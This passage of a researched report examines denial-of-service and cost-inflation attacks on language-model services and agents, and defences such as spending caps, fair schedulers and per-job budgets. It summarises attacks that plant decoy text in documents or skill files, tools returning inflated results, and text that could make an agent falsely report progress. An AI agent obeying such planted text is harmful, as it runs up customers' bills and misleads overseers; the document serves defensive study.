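
When an account reaches its tier's monthly spending cap, Anthropic stops serving its requests until the next month unless Anthropic approves a higher limit. An attack that drives up a customer's bill can therefore also take the customer's application offline. At the costs per query that Aziz and Kibria estimated, a $500 cap would cover roughly 214,000 normal queries but only about 1,240 attacked ones. An application handling 10,000 queries a day would reach the cap in about three hours if every query were attacked.

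A developer can reduce this risk by setting a spending limit below the tier's cap. The developer can raise that limit immediately once usage reaches it, whereas going beyond the tier's cap requires Anthropic's approval. A $400 limit on an account with a $500 cap would stop the spending while leaving $100 to restore the service after removing the planted document.

Google introduced monthly spending caps for individual projects in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *google finally adds gemini api spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Seven months earlier, a billing error had left some developers with charges above $70,000 for services they hadn't used. The cause was Google's mistake rather than an attack, but it shows how large a bill can become before anyone stops it.

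A spending cap can't stop usage that the billing system hasn't yet recorded. According to vibecodehq's blog post *Google Gemini API Now Has Spend Caps*, Google's project caps take effect about ten minutes late, and batch jobs can overshoot them. Where Google's separate spending limit also applies, it should keep the overshoot from ordinary requests to around $10 on the lowest paid tier and $200 on the higher ones.

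Alerts don't interrupt service, but someone has to respond to them. OpenAI can notify customers when usage stays close to a request or token limit, but an attack can be expensive long before that. An alert based on the application's normal spending can go off sooner. In Aziz and Kibria's example of 10,000 queries a day, the normal daily bill is about $23. An alert set at twice that amount would go off within about 17 minutes of the start of an attack on every query. If only one query in 100 were attacked, the daily bill would rise to about $63, and the same alert would take most of a day to go off.

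Separate caps for different applications limit how far an outage spreads. If a tool that reads web pages has its own budget, a planted document can use up that budget and shut down the tool without stopping the company's other products. OpenAI and Google let customers set a spending limit for each project, and Anthropic lets them set one for each workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. Anthropic doesn't allow a spending limit on the default workspace, so a developer who has never created another one has to create it and move the application there before setting a limit.

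## Can a server share capacity so that long requests do not crowd out others?

A rate limit rejects requests even when the server has room for them. A scheduler decides whose request runs next when several are waiting, so it can hold back a heavy account only while others need the capacity, without having to recognise abuse.

### How one long generation delays others

The simplest schedule is first come, first served. On a server that handles one request at a time, a response of 19,700 tokens at 30 tokens a second takes about 11 minutes, and all the requests behind it must wait until it finishes. Liu and colleagues simulated a server of this kind.

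Most production servers use continuous batching instead. They run many requests together, generate one token for each at every step, and let a waiting request join when another finishes. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two widely used serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, still admit waiting requests in order of arrival.

Batching removes most of the delay that long requests cause for other users, as long as the server has free memory. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-8B in batches of 16. Attacks made up between half and three-quarters of the requests, but honest users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

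Long requests can crowd out others when the server runs out of memory for KV caches. A pool with room for 200,000 tokens can hold about 140 complete responses of 1,400 tokens but only ten of 19,700. If the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, it blocks smaller requests behind it that would fit. If the server interrupts a running request to make room, it must later reload or recompute that request's cache. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, the same attack raised the average wait for a first token from 0.15 to 1.8 seconds and the 99th percentile from 0.27 to 58 seconds.

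Long responses also slow the requests running beside them, because the hardware reads the cached tokens of the whole batch at every step. Lee and colleagues measured this with batches of 32 requests. When they increased the cached text per request from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens, each step took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long on two models, but only 1.1 times as long on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses a compressed form of attention.

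### Counting tokens for each client

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* introduced token-level fair scheduling for language models in 2024, with a method called the Virtual Token Counter. The scheduler keeps a running count of the service each client has received:

service = w_in × input tokens + w_out × output tokens

Whenever the batch has room, the scheduler admits the oldest request from the waiting client with the lowest weighted token count. It adds the input tokens to the count on admission and each output token as the model generates it, so it doesn't need to know a response's length in advance. The experiments gave input tokens a weight of 1 and output tokens a weight of 2, following OpenAI's prices.

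When an idle client returns, the scheduler raises its count to at least the lowest count among the clients already waiting. Otherwise, an account that had been quiet for a week would return with a very low count and could monopolise the server until it caught up. The scheduler never lowers a count, so an abuser can't erase past usage by pausing.

Suppose two clients always have requests waiting. One sends factual questions that take about 1,400 output tokens each, and the other sends attack puzzles that take about 19,700 each. Ignoring the prompts, each question adds 2,800 to the first client's count and each puzzle adds 39,400 to the second's, so equal service means about 14 questions for each puzzle. If the server instead alternated between the two clients, the puzzles would take 93% of the output tokens.

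A student whose competition problems take 12,700 tokens is treated about the same as the attacker, getting one answer for every nine questions the first client has answered. A provider can give paying customers a larger share by making their counts rise more slowly. The scheduler also lets any client use spare capacity, so the student is not slowed down at quiet times. The attacker's puzzles also run at full speed then, which does not harm other users, but the operator still has to do all the computation.

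For any two clients that both keep requests waiting, the paper proves a limit on how far their service can diverge:

difference in service ≤ 2 × max(w_in × longest prompt, w_out × M)

where M is the number of tokens the running batch can hold. The proof is short. At any moment, the counts of two waiting clients differ by at most the maximum in this formula. The service a client receives over a period is the change in its count, so the difference can be at most that maximum at the start plus the same amount at the end.

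One experiment had memory for 65,000 tokens, which gives a limit of 260,000 weighted tokens. That is 130,000 output tokens, or the output from between six and seven attack puzzles. The limit does not grow over time. No scheduler that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a running request can guarantee a limit less than half as large.

The researchers also compared schedulers on the Chatbot Arena traffic described earlier.

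| Scheduler | Largest gap in service | Average gap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 760 | 434 | 777 |
| Lowest count, no adjustment after idleness | 750 | 324 | 778 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 368 | 252 | 779 |
| Limit of five requests a minute | 144 | 84 | 340 |

The Virtual Token Counter halved the largest gap without reducing throughput. The request limit left smaller gaps but reduced throughput, as already described. No response in this traffic exceeded 977 tokens, so the results may not apply to reasoning traces twenty times as long.

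The method chooses which request enters the batch but never removes one. A client that sends 20 puzzles while the server is quiet can therefore keep the memory they use after other clients arrive. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting each client's share of memory so that no single client can fill the cache. This would help, though some memory would then sit idle. They note that hard caps on output also help.

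### What a token count leaves out

Equal token counts don't guarantee equal service. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that many short requests and a few long ones with the same total number of tokens had very different waiting times, throughput and hardware use. Processing a prompt mainly uses the processor's arithmetic units, while generating output is limited by memory speed and accounts for more than 90% of the time a request takes.

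Their scheduler, Equinox, keeps two counters for each client. The first represents the user's experience and rises with each request by

(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × (waiting time + predicted running time))

The second counter represents the load on the hardware and rises by the request's predicted throughput multiplied by its predicted hardware utilisation. Equinox weights the first counter at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, then serves the client with the lowest combined score.

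In a test with two very different clients, Equinox cut the average gap in service from 1,106 under the Virtual Token Counter to 151. Most of that gain depended on predicting response lengths well, because with a simpler predictor Equinox's gap was 1,005. Adding the simpler predictor to the Virtual Token Counter raised its average gap to 2,993.

Equinox may be a poor defence against output-length abuse, because its first counter discounts requests that take a long time. If the formula measures time in seconds and the model generates 30 tokens a second, a 1,400-token answer adds about 990 to the sender's counter and a 19,700-token answer adds about 1,180. The longer answer would add only 1.2 times as much as the shorter one, compared with 14 times under the Virtual Token Counter. Wei and colleagues didn't test attacks. Their predictor also sorts responses into three length classes, and almost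 every reasoning response would fall into the longest, which covers anything above 210 tokens.

Fair ordering can also waste cached computation. When several requests begin with the same text, such as a long document, the server can process that text once and reuse the result. This works best if the server runs those requests together, but they often come from one client, and a fair scheduler keeps switching between clients. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* that if the server always favours the longest shared opening, a malicious client could monopolise it by sending many requests with the same long opening.

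Their compromise gives each client an allowance. The scheduler favours requests that can reuse cached text, but only from clients with some allowance left, and it tops up the allowances once every waiting client has used theirs. It charges only for input the server hasn't already cached. The limit on the difference in service becomes

difference in service ≤ 2 × (w_in × longest prompt + w_out × M + Q)

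where Q is the size of each top-up. A larger Q allows more reuse and less fairness. The method achieved up to 2.87 times the throughput of the Virtual Token Counter and was slightly less fair. The four test workloads had average outputs of 15 to 256 tokens. Reusing a prompt saves a much smaller share of the work when the model then reasons for thousands of tokens, so the conflict should matter less for puzzles than for questions about long documents.

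### A scheduler built for this attack

PD3F, the reputation-based defence described earlier, combines fair scheduling with limits on output. Zhang and colleagues published it in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. Its "resource index" consists of two scores. The first compares a request's consumption with that of the average honest request:

consumption = ‖(time, processor load, output length)‖ / ‖average honest values‖

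where ‖ ‖ is the length of the vector. Output length runs to thousands of tokens, so unless the software rescales the three values it will dominate this score. The second score measures how closely the request's pattern of time, memory, input length and output length resembles the honest average.

PD3F gives each user a separate queue and serves the users with the highest reputation first. A request that looks normal on both scores raises the user's reputation, by more if it used few resources. A request that looks normal on only one score lowers it slightly, and one that looks abnormal on both lowers it in proportion to the resources the request used. Users who have waited a long time regain reputation, up to the starting level, which keeps honest users from waiting forever but also lets abusers recover. PD3F can only score a request after it finishes, so a new account's first attack runs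 before the account loses any reputation.

Reputation also sets the soft limit on output described earlier. Past that limit, PD3F pushes harder towards the end marker if the response repeats itself. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under attack ended at around 1,000 tokens instead of running to the cap of 4,096.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The three attacks were AutoDoS, gibberish found by automated search, and one that relies on poisoned training data. With the defence, honest users in most tests completed more than four times as many requests per unit of time as when the server handled requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as when it took users in turn. The largest gain, under AutoDoS, was nearly 500%.

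The reputation queue and the output limits both contributed to the defence. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama under AutoDoS, replacing the reputation queue with simple turn-taking cut throughput for honest users by about two-thirds. Removing the output limits made the whole workload take 3.6 times as long.

These gains would probably be smaller on a production server. The researchers ran one request at a time to maximise the defence's effect, whereas continuous batching already removes much of the delay when memory is available.

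The results for honest users are mixed, although the paper reports no significant harm to them. With no attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama took 67% longer to finish the workload than under first-come, first-served scheduling, while four of the other five models finished faster. Accuracy on MMLU fell by four or five percentage points on all three models tested. On GSM8K, it was unchanged on one model and rose on the other two. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so chance could explain many of these changes in accuracy.

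The risk is greater on a reasoning model. If honest outputs averaged 1,400 tokens, a user with no reputation left would have a soft limit of twice that, or 2,800 tokens. Qwen3-32B uses more than four times as many on a typical competition problem. PD3F could also end the response before the answer begins if it made the end marker more likely during the reasoning, so it would need to close the reasoning first, as budget forcing does.

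### Putting long jobs last

Another approach is to serve the shortest requests first. Suppose a 19,700-token request arrives just before ten 1,400-token requests at a server that handles one request at a time and generates 30 tokens a second. If the server handles them in order of arrival, the short requests wait more than 14 minutes on average to start. If it handles the short ones first, they wait 3.5 minutes on average and the long one waits less than 8 minutes.

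*Ranking Before Serving* (2025) argues that this policy will matter more as reasoning models make response lengths vary more. *Clairvoyant* (2026) applies it to servers that run one request at a time, since continuous batching already lets short requests join a running batch.

The server has to predict which jobs are short, and the earlier results showed that these predictions are rough. An attacker who finds puzzles that the server mistakes for short jobs would get them served first. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2025) proposes ranking requests by urgency and importance instead, but an attacker can also write a prompt that sounds urgent.

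A server that can pause long jobs doesn't need to predict which requests will be long. FastServe, a scheduler that *Frontier* (2026) discusses, uses several queues with different priorities. In such a system, a request drops to a lower queue each time it uses up its allotted time, so new short requests overtake a long puzzle. But the paused request's cache must stay in memory, move elsewhere, or be recomputed, and recomputing it takes longer the more the model has written. *Frontier* also questions whether favouring short requests still works for reasoning models, because one session can involve several rounds of hidden planning before the user sees an answer.

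A provider can also send long jobs to separate servers. If jobs above 8,000 tokens can use only 20% of the hardware, abusive long jobs can't take more than that, but legitimate long jobs have to share the same 20%. Customers who can wait for a long proof or report can choose slower service at a lower price. Lee and colleagues list discounted "flex" and "batch" tiers from several providers.

All these policies can starve legitimate long requests. If short requests arrive fast enough to fill the server, a strict shortest-first policy never starts the long ones. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority as it waits. *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2026) adds ageing to a scheduler that relies on predictions.

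Lee and colleagues take a different approach in Duru, a scheduler for AI agents that make many model calls. They measure delay relative to the length of the job:

slowdown = (running time + waiting time) / time the job would take alone

Duru gives priority to the jobs furthest behind their fair share, which it measures by slowdown, adjusted for how busy the server is. A ten-minute job that takes thirty minutes on a shared server has a slowdown of 3, as does a one-minute job that takes three minutes. If a delayed job can't start because memory is reserved for others, Duru can admit it anyway. Across 15 test settings, Duru reduced the adjusted slowdown at the 99th percentile by 44% on average, with throughput between 92% and 127% of the baseline system's. Duru would protect an attacker's long job in the same way, because it measures only delay.

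### Many accounts and innocent readers

Fair scheduling divides capacity among clients, so an attacker can get more by appearing as several. If n honest clients and k attacker accounts all keep requests waiting, then

attackers' share = k / (n + k)

With 100 honest clients waiting, an attacker with one account gets about 1% of the capacity, and an attacker with 100 accounts gets half. Capacity is shared only among clients with waiting requests, so when ten honest clients are waiting, an attacker needs only ten accounts to get half. The defence therefore depends on how well identity checks prevent an attacker from opening many accounts. Duru divides capacity among agent tasks instead of accounts, so an attacker might get a larger share with a single account by starting more tasks.

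Indirect abuse gets around fair scheduling without extra accounts. When a planted document makes a model reason for thousands of extra tokens, the scheduler counts them against the innocent user who asked the question, and that user's next request waits longer. PD3F could also lower the user's reputation and shorten later answers. If a thousand users' requests include the same poisoned page, each user may stay within a fair share while their combined load slows the service for everyone.

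When all of an application's users share one account, the provider's scheduler treats them as a single client, so one user's long requests can crowd out the others, as happens with rate limits. The developer therefore needs to queue requests and count tokens separately for each user before sending the requests to the provider.

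## How should spending be limited when an agent makes many calls?

An agent is software that runs a model in a loop with tools, such as a search or a file editor. On each call, the model can request a tool, and the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation for the next call. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A job that changes several program files can take dozens of calls, and a token cap on each call doesn't limit how many there are. With a cap of 4,000 output tokens per call, 30 calls can still generate 120,000 tokens, which cost $3 at $25 per million.

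Input also adds to the bill. Each call contains the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, and the provider charges for that text again.

### Paying for the same text at every call

Suppose a job takes ten calls and begins with a 2,000-token prompt. The table excludes the model's replies and uses the earlier price of $5 per million input tokens.

| Large tool results | Input in the tenth call | Input over ten calls | Cost |
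|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20,000 | $0.10 |
| One of 20,000 tokens, after the first call | 22,000 | 200,000 | $1.00 |
| One of 20,000 tokens after every call | 182,000 | 920,000 | $4.60 |

For N calls, a prompt of P tokens and results of R tokens, the totals are

one result: N × P + (N − 1) × R

a result after every call: N × P + R × N × (N − 1) / 2

A single document makes the job ten times as expensive, although no call has more than 22,000 input tokens. If the provider caches the document and charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, the document costs about $0.18 over the job instead of $0.90.

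*Persistent Billable State* includes a small test of this effect on GPT-5.5. The model had to fetch three pages from a document tool. When the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only, each of the next three calls had 404 to 407 extra input tokens. When they padded every page, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214. The model completed the task in all eight sessions, so checking its answers would not have revealed the added cost.

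### Planted text in coding agents

Kumar and colleagues tested their decoys on three coding agents. They planted the decoys in project descriptions, program code and skill files, which contain instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They used 30 altered samples of each type, and each task had three unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program works. Decoys in skill files had the largest effect.

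| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, normal and attacked | Increase | Output tokens, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 and 795 | 4.3× | 2,657 and 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 and 622 | 2.8× | 2,495 and 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 and 9,175 | 12.7× | 182 and 389 |

The figure for Codex is 4.0 in the paper's text but 4.3 when calculated from its token counts. Every unit test passed with and without the decoys, so a developer who checked only whether the program worked would not have noticed a difference.

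Counting only reasoning tokens also understates the attack's effect on two of the agents, Codex and Claude Code. Both wrote extra files to solve the decoy problems, and this output made up more than 90% of their additional tokens. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three agents, but its combined reasoning and output tokens rose about fourfold, slightly more than Codex's. Each agent ran on a different model, so the test can't show whether the agent software or the model caused the differences.

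At $25 per million output tokens, each attacked job would have cost about 20 cents more than normal. A $5 limit per job would not have stopped any of them. An attack of this size becomes expensive when many jobs load the same skill file.

### When a tool keeps sending more text

In the main experiments in *Persistent Billable State*, an attacker controls the results of a tool that the developer has already connected. The tool returns plausible but inflated results that encourage the agent to keep asking for more. Most of the extra cost comes from repeated input rather than overlong output, but both are charged to the same bill, so a spending limit on the whole job covers both.

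Across 243 sessions on six model families, the highest ratio of total input to the first call's input was 14,293. This ratio is not an amplification factor, because normal sessions can also send far more input in total than in their first call. Their median ratio ranged from 1 to 55, depending on the model.

At list prices, the median attacked session cost about 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. The median normal session cost 1.4 cents, but it came from a different task and only nine normal sessions had prices. When attacked and normal sessions used the same four-turn task and the costs included discounts for cached text, the simplest attack raised the cost by only 25% on one provider and 31% on another. Another attack made no difference to the cost on one provider and coincided with a 12% lower cost on the other.

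Spending depends a lot on how long the agent keeps going. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the input ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of turns. All nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama-3.3-70B ended within two turns, which kept the ratio low.

Deleting old tool results would prevent the repeated charges, but agents often need those results. The researchers tested an agent on two providers, using 12 tasks that required earlier results. With the old results deleted, the agent completed two tasks on each provider. With the old results replaced by short summaries of the facts, the agent completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other. On tasks where the current result repeated what the agent needed, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than summarising or deleting it.

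### Four controls and the jobs they interrupt

The researchers propose four controls that the agent software checks before each new call. These are the settings for the middle of three strictness levels.

| Control | What it limits | Middle setting |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Input tokens | 20,000 per turn and 50,000 per session |
| D2 | Growth in the prompt since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth is also above 2,000 tokens |
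| D3 | Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| D4 | Money | $0.10 per session |

In replays of 41 recorded attacks, the controls stopped every attack at all three levels. D2 stopped most of them, usually by the second or third turn. The controls also stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a provider's limit on request size had already ended the other two.

D2 raised only two false alarms in 1,050 normal runs, but D3, at the middle setting, interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. The researchers then changed D3 to limit consecutive turns only when the prompt was also growing unusually fast. The revised D3 interrupted none of the 60 jobs, though the researchers had used those same jobs to design the change. D4 still stopped seven.

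An agent that reads long documents would also need looser settings for D1 and D2, because the single 20,000-token document in the earlier example would trigger both at the second call.

D4 is the only one of the four that directly counts output. Kumar and colleagues' general-purpose decoy added only about 330 tokens to a prompt, so D1 and D2 would probably miss it even if it triggered thousands of reasoning tokens. At $25 per million output tokens, D4's 10-cent limit pays for 4,000. That is less than half of what Codex used under attack, but only about 1.4 times its normal use, so the limit would stop many legitimate coding jobs.

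The researchers also looked for such controls in public code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to models. They read the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects. Of these, 17 had at least one of the four controls, one limited cost, and none had all four. An earlier, faster scan of selected files in 3,830 projects found controls in only 1.9%, but it missed most of those the full reading found.

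These projects mostly provide or connect tools, and they may not be the right place for a spending limit. When the researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software, the maintainers closed the report and replied that the host application should limit how tool results return to the model. The researchers agree, because only the host knows the task, the budget and whether another call is about to start. The scan therefore shows that developers can't rely on the tool side for protection, but it doesn't measure how many host applications have their own limits.

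### What causes overruns in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 cases in which agents cost more than expected. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept reports that described a loss, a mechanism or a maintainer's acknowledgement. The catalogue also includes 47 acknowledged gaps, feature requests and borderline cases, for a total of 110 entries. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported budget problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

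Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Work passed to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

A second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with the first, so the exact counts matter less than the range of causes. The largest loss was about $2,150 for one user. Another user spent $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop of compaction, which summarises old conversation to free up space.

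Khan describes the overruns as benign, meaning that nobody caused them deliberately. They are still useful evidence for limiting spending on the whole job, because that limit works the same way whether the cause is an attacker or a faulty retry rule.

### Counting before or after the call

Many agent tools check spending only after a response arrives, when its actual cost is available. A job can therefore exceed its limit by the price of at least one response. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen describes asking Claude Code for a 5,000-word essay with a 5-cent limit. The essay arrived complete and cost 15.2 cents.

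Anthropic documents this behaviour and advises customers to leave some headroom. Sub-agents' spending counts towards the limit, but those already running can spend more before Claude Code stops them. If each finishes only its current call, then

highest spending ≈ limit + calls in progress × highest cost of one call

One call with a 100,000-token prompt and an output cap of 32,000 tokens can cost $1.30 at the prices used above. A job with a $5 limit and four calls in progress could therefore spend about $10. Lowering the output cap on each call reduces that total.

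Khan tested several products on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a spending limit of 2 cents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limited the number of steps, while LiteLLM and a monitoring add-on added up spending after each call. All five setups overspent in all 30 runs. Khan's own software, which refused any call that might exceed the limit, never overspent. The runs were nearly identical, so they are closer to one clear demonstration than to 30 separate results.

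Khan's method reserves the most a call could cost before starting it:

start the call only if: spent + reserved + highest cost of this call ≤ limit

The software returns the unused part of each reservation after the call. In the default version, the reservation was typically four to six times the actual cost, so the software refused calls that would have fitted within the limit. In one trial with a 5-cent limit, it completed 22 of 40 small tasks and refused the other 18 with almost a cent left.

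Khan says the guarantee doesn't cover reasoning models, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning beyond the requested maximum. The OpenAI and Anthropic output limits described earlier do include reasoning, so a reservation based on them should be enough, but it would be large. An agent with a $1 budget and a cap of 32,000 output tokens per call would have to reserve 80 cents each time, and would stop once it had spent 20 cents.

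### Budgets shared by several sub-agents

A limit can also fail when several sub-agents spend from the same budget at once. In Khan's test, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units and each needed 23. All three checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so they all went ahead and spent a total of 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

Khan's solution uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler can enforce rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data. A budget is a value that the program can't copy. Spending from it uses up that value and produces a new one with the remainder, and dividing it among sub-agents also uses it up. A program that spends the same budget twice doesn't compile, so the programmer finds the mistake before the agent runs.

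The Rust compiler prevents the bookkeeping mistake, but ordinary arithmetic enforces the spending limit. A correctly written Python counter that let only one sub-agent reserve money at a time also never overspent. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as the Rust version. Dividing the budget can leave sub-agents with too little to start. Each of the three sub-agents received 20 units, less than the 31 that the software tried to reserve, so none could start. With a budget of 100, all three finished.

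Khan writes that the method is "not an adversarial defense". Crafted inputs could make the software underestimate a call's cost, and code outside the protected part of the program could create new budgets or bypass them. The method still limits the loss, whatever the cause, as long as the estimates hold.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that start other agents. It counts each use against the limits of the agent responsible and every agent above it, so a job can't exceed its limit by delegating work. If the software can't determine whether a call went through, it counts the maximum.

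### Limits in current products

Agent products limit different things, and each limit leaves a different gap.

| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it | Products that offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per job | Endless loops | A few very expensive turns | Claude Code, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen |
| Size of a tool result | One huge document | Many medium-sized results, or a short decoy | Claude Code |
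| Tokens per job | Long jobs of any kind | Differences in price, if it counts input and output alike | Pydantic AI |
| Money per job | Spending beyond a set amount | Calls in progress, if the software counts afterwards | Claude Code |

A turn limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit. In another of Khan's tests, products that limited only the number of steps spent up to 14 times the target of about half a cent. Token limits can also be too low for ordinary work. Khan's catalogue includes an example from Pydantic AI's own documentation that failed because it exceeded the default limit.

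Claude Code's command-line tool has no turn limit by default. Users can limit turns and spending only in the mode for unattended runs, and the spending limit relies on an estimate that can differ from the bill. Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in production.

According to NUILab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits*, Claude Code limits a tool result to 25,000 tokens by default and warns at 10,000. At $5 per million tokens, a maximum-size result costs 12.5 cents each time the agent resends it without a cache discount. The limit can frustrate honest users. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* shows a legitimate result of 25,013 tokens being rejected, and advises customers to raise the limit.

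Claude Code Cheat Sheet's *Claude Code v2.1.91* (2026) reports that since April 2026, tool providers have also been able to declare that their results may contain up to 500,000 characters. That is roughly 125,000 tokens of English text. The change helps with large files and databases, but a limit that the tool's owner can raise offers little protection if an attacker controls the tool.

### When the limit stops a job

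Stopping an agent at a spending limit can do more than leave a response incomplete, because the agent may already have changed files, sent messages or updated a database. If the limit stops it between two changes that depend on each other, the user has to pay for the work so far and repair the result. *Agent libOS* notes that a failure in the accounting can't undo an action that has already taken effect.

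A turn limit can make a finished job look like a failure. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude runs tests, reads the relevant files, then fixes the code and tests it again over three turns, and reports success in a fourth. A limit of two turns would stop it before the fix. With a limit of three, the code would work, but the user would receive an error and no final message.

A warning before the limit can prevent some of this. In Kumar and colleagues' test, Codex used about 2,800 tokens normally and about 10,700 with a planted skill file, so a warning at twice the normal amount would have come about halfway through the attacked job. The developer needs a separate normal amount for each kind of work, since a question about a folder may take two turns and a large code change may take dozens.

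Software can use checkpoints to release money in stages. *Persistent Billable State* tested this on 24 ten-step jobs, comparing a fixed budget of 10 cents with one that could rise to 13 and then 16 cents as the agent completed steps. The agent finished 13 jobs with the fixed budget and 22 with the staged one. The fixed budget stopped nine jobs, all after nine of the ten steps. Average spending rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents per job, but spending per completed job fell from about 18 cents to 12. The researchers didn't test a fixed budget of 16 cents, so the larger maximum may explain the whole improvement.

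In that system, the host software has to verify each step before it releases more money, and a progress report from the model or a tool doesn't count as verification. An attacker's text that can make an agent keep working might also make it report that it has nearly finished.

When software can't verify an agent's progress, it can pause the job and ask a person to approve more spending. The request should show how much the job has cost, what has changed and which source or tool used the most tokens. Without these details, most people will probably approve it. Pausing works less well for a job that runs overnight, so the owner may want to authorise a small reserve in advance.

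Anthropic says that resuming a stopped Claude Code session restores the full context from earlier turns. Any planted text still in that context would return too, and the customer would pay for it again. The new limit doesn't count spending from earlier runs, so a script that automatically resumes stopped jobs has no overall limit unless the developer keeps a separate total. After a suspicious overrun, it is safer to start a new session from the saved work and leave out the source that caused the overrun.

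An agent that writes code can work in a separate copy of the project, and the developer can merge the changes once the job is complete. Actions such as payments and emails are harder to undo, so before an agent starts a series of them, the software should check that the remaining budget covers the whole series.
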